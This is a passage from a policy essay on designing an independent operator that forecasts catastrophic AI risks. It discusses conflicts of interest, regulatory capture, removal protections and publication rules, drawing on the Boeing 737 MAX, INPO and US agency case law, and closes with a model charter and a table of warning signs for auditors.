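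These pressures are a reason to separate the forecaster from the regulator. An agency that does both jobs can raise a forecast to justify an order it already wants, or lower one to avoid a fight with a laboratory. A separate operator can be held accountable only for accuracy, leaving the regulator responsible for the decision. Separation doesn't completely remove the temptation to adjust forecasts, since the operator's staff will know the threshold that triggers an order. But they can withhold that threshold from an AI evaluator, which gives it an advantage over human forecasters.

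Separation also lets each body blame the other, since the regulator can claim it only followed the forecast and the operator can claim it only supplied one. To prevent this, the regulator should have a few days after a forecast crosses the threshold to either issue the order or record its own probability and its reasons for disagreeing. Anyone reviewing its decisions could then score the regulator's forecasts alongside the operator's whenever a release goes ahead.

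### Who has to prove what

Some critics think evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation lets companies carry on until an outsider proves that a particular system is dangerous. The essay says companies should have to prove that their research is safe, because leading experts warn of extinction and disagree about how to prevent it. It quotes the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive and do not aim to designate any system as "safe".

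A commenter replied that, in common-law countries, the public has to persuade legislators before any such duty exists. The US Food and Drug Administration gained the power to make manufacturers prove that drugs were safe and effective only in 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a disaster. Another commenter argued that working evaluators make a strict law easier to pass, because legislators only have to make the evaluators' work compulsory. Both commenters defend evaluation as a step towards stronger rules, but neither shows that the public should carry the burden once those rules exist.

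Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view from the ControlAI adviser and say that people who want restrictions must justify their estimates. Abaluck's scheme falls between the two because the burden of proof moves from the public to the laboratory when the trigger is reached.

The law must still specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the evaluators' forecasts range from 0.5% to 6% and the trigger is 3%. If the regulator must prove danger, it can rely only on the lowest forecast, so the work continues. The work stops if the laboratory must instead prove safety, because the highest forecast then counts. Leaving the decision to the regulator's discretion would bring back the political pressure that a fixed trigger is meant to reduce.

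A reasonable compromise is to make the burden of proof depend on how long the order lasts. A high forecast from one evaluator could justify halting work at one laboratory for a week or two while an independent team reruns the evaluators and checks the records. To extend the halt, the regulator should have to present the audit's findings or show that the laboratory withheld what the auditors needed. A laboratory that wants to release a model with a dangerous new capability should have to show that its safeguards work, because it can test them beforehand and nobody can undo the release.

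## Writing rules that keep the operator independent

Halting a laboratory's work for even two weeks could cost it billions of dollars, so an operator whose forecasts can lead to a halt will come under pressure. Laboratories will argue for lower risk forecasts. The government may want low forecasts for a domestic company it favours and high ones for a company it dislikes. The operator's managers will want a bigger budget and to avoid blame. A rule that guards against one of these pressures can make another worse. For example, a rule that stops ministers from dismissing the operator's head also makes it hard to remove a head who has become too friendly with the laboratories.

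The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that made employers audit AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change their behaviour much. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper also warns about capture and "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies because newcomers can't afford to comply. Charging every laboratory the same fee for forecasting could create such a moat, which is a reason to base the fee on computing costs.

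Capture is hard to observe in forecasts of very rare events, so an operator's rules should cover things people can check, such as who employs the staff, who pays them and who changed a forecast.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees depended on the company for their pay and careers.

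The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, and considered the result catastrophic. US House investigators found that some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this work for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Delegating the FAA's work to Boeing employees wasn't the only failure, since Boeing later admitted that two other employees had deceived FAA officials about the software.

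A forecasting operator will be tempted to delegate in the same way, because a laboratory's engineers know its records best. Those engineers can explain the records and correct mistakes, but nobody paid by a laboratory should choose what the evaluators read or run tests on the operator's behalf.

### Job offers and shares

People can also favour a company they have just left or hope to join. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has written an independence standard called AEF-1. Its checklist asks whether evaluators work *simultaneously* for the company they are evaluating or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this question misses anyone who resigned last month or has a job offer. He says that in one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the form recorded no simultaneous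 employment. AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts that should cover these cases, but people are more likely to remember a conflict if the form asks about it.

Scientific journals are stricter. Bak-Coleman notes that PNAS asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A four-year ban on hiring from laboratories would exclude too many of the people who understand how laboratories work. A reasonable compromise is to make staff disclose four years of past work and stand aside from forecasts about a former employer for two years.

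A written rule also protects staff from politicians. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Trump administration pushed out Collin Burns, the head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. A published rule would have settled before his appointment whether those ties disqualified him. It would also make such ties harder for any government to use as a pretext for firing someone.

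Restricting where staff work next is harder. California, where several leading laboratories are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining another company, so a waiting period in an employment contract might be unenforceable. Legislators should instead forbid laboratories to hire the operator's staff until the waiting period ends. The operator should pay people while they wait. If it had 240 staff, a tenth of them left for laboratories each year and each received $300,000 for a year's wait, the cost would be $7.2m, or 6% of the $120m budget estimated earlier. That is affordable, but the rule may put off good applicants who don't want to close off the best-paid jobs in their field.

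Shares create a more direct conflict. An analyst with $5m of OpenAI shares would lose $500,000 if a pause cut their value by 10%. An analyst with Anthropic shares could be biased the other way, because Anthropic might gain from a pause at OpenAI. Companies can have such conflicts too. Bak-Coleman points out that in 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now an assessor at OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, but it doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

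Disclosing financial interests is the mildest remedy. It works reasonably well for a published report, because readers can decide how far to trust it, but much less well for a sealed forecast, which the public can't see. The operator's staff should therefore hold no shares in laboratories or their main suppliers. New employees who own shares in a private company may have to wait for a chance to sell them, and until then they could work on computer security or score forecasts that have already resolved. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California has passed a law creating a registry of evaluators, which would be a natural place to publish any remaining interests.

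### When an industry polices itself

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-led body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* objects that such proposals assume industry funding, which raises the same concerns as letting bond issuers pay for their ratings.

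The best case for self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO shows the grades to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, which embarrasses those with badly run plants in front of their peers. The grades also affect the companies' insurance premiums.

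Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant is run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. Many observers give INPO some of the credit, but government rules also became stricter after the accident, so it's unclear from the trend alone how much of the drop was due to INPO. Inspectors from both INPO and the government failed for years to catch corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which by 2002 had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

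The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard history of INPO, thought INPO depended on the backing of the government regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning letter to the leaders of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives soon left.

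AI laboratories meet few of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition | Nuclear companies | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| An accident at one harms all | Yes; another meltdown could have closed the industry | Partly; an accident could bring new laws, but a rival might also gain customers |
| Companies can share safety secrets | Yes; most had regional monopolies and did not compete | Only in part; they race for the same customers and researchers |
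| A regulator can shut an operation down | Yes, through its licence | The EU can keep a model off its market; no US law requires a licence |
| Everyone agrees how to measure good practice | Largely; reactors are similar and shutdowns are easy to count | No; laboratories don't even count losses of control in the same way |

An industry body could help laboratories share ways of containing agents. But it shouldn't run the evaluators, because the companies that fund it would gain from forecasts of low risk and no licensing regulator backs it. Even a fully independent assessor needs a regulator's backing. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy and Technology's paper, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as Broadband Breakfast reports.

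### Promotion and safety in one agency

Moving risk forecasting from industry to a public body doesn't help if that body also has a reason to play down danger. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1957 it published an estimate of the damage from a major reactor accident. When researchers updated the estimate in 1964 and 1965, the estimated damage was much worse, and the commission did not publish the update. It released the papers only in 1973, after people pressed for their release.

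Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to a separate agency. Attitudes didn't change immediately, partly because many of the same people stayed on as regulators. A presidential inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived.

Critics of the split argue that an agency responsible only for safety has no reason to care about the benefits it prevents. Congress partly accepted this argument in 2024, when it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to include in its mission that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The objection is fair against a regulator with a single aim, but weaker against a separate forecasting operator, which only states probabilities and leaves the regulator to weigh the benefits. The law that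 creates the operator should not require it to promote AI, help national companies or win an AI race.

### Who can dismiss the head

Fixed terms are the traditional protection against a hostile government, and longer terms protect better. If five board members serve staggered five-year terms, one place becomes vacant each year, and a president fills four of the five in a four-year term. With ten-year terms, a place becomes vacant every two years, so the president fills only two. But a poor choice then stays for a decade, in a field where technical knowledge can be out of date within a year. Long terms therefore suit a board that enforces the rules more than the people who build the evaluators.

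A fixed term offers little protection if the president can end it at any time. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that Congress can't stop the president from dismissing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. By law, the president could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these, and wrote that keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their removal.

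DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protection is now vulnerable, so half of the 1974 solution may no longer hold. If a US agency both ran the evaluators and ordered pauses, its protection would almost certainly be vulnerable too.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court voted five to four to temporarily block the removal of a Federal Reserve governor, holding that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. But this exception relies on a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the early republic, and no AI agency could claim such a history.

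In the ruling, however, the Supreme Court wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and quoted an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* suggests that agencies in the legislative branch may escape the rule. Congress could therefore place a forecasting operator alongside its own audit office, with power to read and report but not to give orders, though nobody has tested this for AI.

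Two features of Abaluck's scheme could cause trouble for such an operator. The first is compulsory access. The court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, so the regulator may have to demand the records and pass them on. The second is an automatic trigger. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the court struck down a budget law under which the head of Congress's audit office used deficit forecasts to specify spending cuts that the president then had to order. The office's head was exercising executive power, although only Congress could start his removal. A court might well reach the same conclusion if a forecast from Congress's own operator automatically stopped a laboratory. The scheme would be easier to defend if the regulator decided whether to issue the order, as recommended earlier for other reasons.

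A private operator may still face these limits. In 2010 the court treated the overseer of company auditors as part of the government for constitutional purposes, although Congress had set it up as a private nonprofit. An ordinary contractor is different because the government doesn't appoint its head, but it can usually end the contract.

### Making a dismissal matter less

Since American law may not protect the director, a founder should give the director less power over the forecasts. If the director can't alter a forecast or replace an evaluator without a second body's consent, a president gains little by appointing a friendly one. AI evaluators help because they can keep running under the same instructions after everyone in charge has left. A director who disagrees with a forecast could attach their own signed estimate.

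The Center for AI Standards and Innovation shows what can happen without such rules. Straight Arrow News reported in July that the centre had lost its third head in about a year. That head, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the administration didn't say why, according to NDTV. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A law requiring the centre to publish every quarter, whoever was in charge, would at least have made stopping publication illegal. DLA Piper warns that dismissals can leave an agency with too few members to act, so forecasts should go out even when the board lacks a quorum.

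Multi-year funding protects the operator from yearly threats to its budget, but this protection can fail if the operator's head must request the money. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head declined to request the next instalment, and later that year Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. The fee pool should therefore pay the operator automatically each quarter. A legislature could still cut the payments, but it would have to change the law openly.

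### The operator's own ambitions

Guaranteed funding also makes it harder to punish an operator that has become complacent, and it doesn't remove the temptation to expand. If the legislature increased a $120m budget by 10% after any year in which a forecast passed the trigger, one alarm would be worth $12m a year to the operator. A budget formula based on the number of laboratories and questions avoids this, as long as the operator can't add questions on its own.

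A public review of the operator every five years, with no automatic closure, is safer than an expiry date after which the operator closes unless legislators renew it. An expiry date would stop the operator from continuing after it is no longer useful, but it would also give laboratories a fixed date by which to lobby for its closure, and give the operator a reason to please them beforehand.

To reduce fear of blame, the law should protect staff who make an honest forecast that turns out badly, but not anyone who hides evidence or alters a forecast. The operator's published record should also cover all its resolved questions, so that one memorable mistake doesn't decide its reputation.

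Publication is a good check on all three pressures, but immediate publication could reveal laboratories' secrets or help an attacker. The operator can keep a forecast secret at first and still prove later that nobody has changed it. It must first add a long random string to the forecast file. It then computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one digit, and publishes the code the same day. When it later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and compare. Without the random string, an outsider could discover the forecast early by trying every possible probability until the code matched, since a probability given to the nearest tenth of a percentage point has only about 1,000 possible values.

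A second operator makes it harder to suppress a warning, but only if different people control each operator. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government will silence an operator during its term. If different authorities protect the two operators and the risks are independent, the chance that the government silences both is 4%. If one minister can dismiss the heads of both, that chance is close to 20%. The operators should therefore answer to different authorities, for example one to the regulator and one to the legislature. A government could still quote whichever forecast it preferred, so the law should require both to be published together.

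Finally, someone outside has to check that the operator follows its own rules. This outside auditor checks whether the re-checks were random, the list of staff interests is complete and each change to a forecast has a recorded reason. The job is much simpler than the operator's because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether 3% is the right forecast, so there is less need for another auditor to check the first. A national audit office already has people who can do this, provided they get security clearance.

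### A model charter

A founder could adapt the following text. The periods and percentages are starting points, not findings.

1. **Purpose.** The operator forecasts the events on a public list. It does not promote AI or give orders to laboratories.
2. **Board.** Five members serve single ten-year terms, one ending every two years. The legislature appoints them from candidates whom scientific academies nominate.
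3. **Dismissal.** The legislature may remove a member only for incapacity, misconduct or breach of this charter, after notice and a hearing. If national law lets someone else dismiss a member, that person must publish the reasons the same day.
4. **Control of forecasts.** No board member, official or laboratory may alter a forecast. The director may attach a signed dissent. Forecasting continues if the board lacks a quorum.
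5. **Money.** The common pool pays a fixed sum automatically each quarter, under a formula set for five years. The operator accepts no other money from laboratories, their investors or their main suppliers.
6. **Staff.** Staff disclose four years of past work and hold no shares in laboratories or their main suppliers. They do not forecast for a former employer for two years. They report any job approach within two days and stop work on that laboratory.
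7. **Departures.** No laboratory may employ a former member of staff for one year. The operator pays that person meanwhile.
8. **Delegation.** No laboratory employee selects evidence or runs tests for the operator.
9. **Laboratory comments.** A laboratory may correct facts in writing. The operator keeps the forecast from before and after each correction and sends both to the regulator.
10. **Publication.** The regulator receives each forecast immediately, and the public receives its fingerprint the same day. The operator publishes the forecast within 90 days unless the auditor agrees that it would still reveal a dangerous or commercial secret.
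11. **Second operator.** An operator under a different authority re-checks a random 20% of forecasts. The two sets of results appear together.
12. **Audit.** The national audit office reports every year on compliance with this charter. The operator replies publicly within 60 days and either makes each recommended change or explains its refusal.

In the United States, an operator under articles 2 and 3 would have to belong to the legislative branch, and its powers would be limited as described above. A country whose constitution allows independent agencies could give the same charter to an ordinary public body.

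### Warning signs to count

The auditor should publish the following figures every quarter. The levels in the last column are also suggestions, and crossing one is a reason to investigate but does not prove misconduct.

| Warning sign | What to count | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories talk forecasts down | Forecasts that fell or rose after a laboratory's comments | 15 or more of 20 changes are downwards |
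| Re-checks fade away | Share of forecasts that the second operator re-checks | Below 15% for two quarters |
| Staff leave for laboratories | Share of departing staff who join one within two years | Above a third |
| Forecasts stop just short of the trigger | With a 3% trigger, forecasts from 2.5% to 3% and from 3% to 3.5% | More than three times as many in the lower band |
| Alarms follow the budget calendar | Average forecast in the quarter before a funding decision, compared with other quarters | A repeated rise that the re-checks do not show |
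| Publication slows | Forecasts still secret after 90 days | More than 10% |
| Nobody is in charge | Days that the director's post has been vacant or in temporary hands | More than 120 |
| Refusals go unchallenged | Refused requests for records that the operator did not report to the regulator | Any |

If changes were equally likely to go up or down, at least 15 of 20 would go down only about 2% of the time. But laboratories mostly challenge forecasts they consider too high, so even justified corrections will tend to lower them. To separate justified corrections from successful lobbying, the auditor can give the second operator the same new facts without revealing that they came from the laboratory. If the second operator's forecast hardly changes while the first operator's drops from 4% to 2%, the first operator should explain the difference.

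Any honest operator will also make more low forecasts than high ones, so it's normal to see some excess of forecasts below the trigger. A sudden excess below 3% after the regulator lowers the trigger from 5% to 3% would be more suspicious, especially if the staff know the new level and the AI evaluators don't.

Few people leave in any one quarter, so the auditor should combine several years of staff figures. It should compare each departing employee's last six months of forecasts about their future employer with the second operator's forecasts for the same laboratory. An operator that knows what the auditor measures may score well without obeying the rules, for example by sending only its easiest forecasts for re-checking. The auditor should therefore draw the sample itself and add one or two unannounced measures each year.
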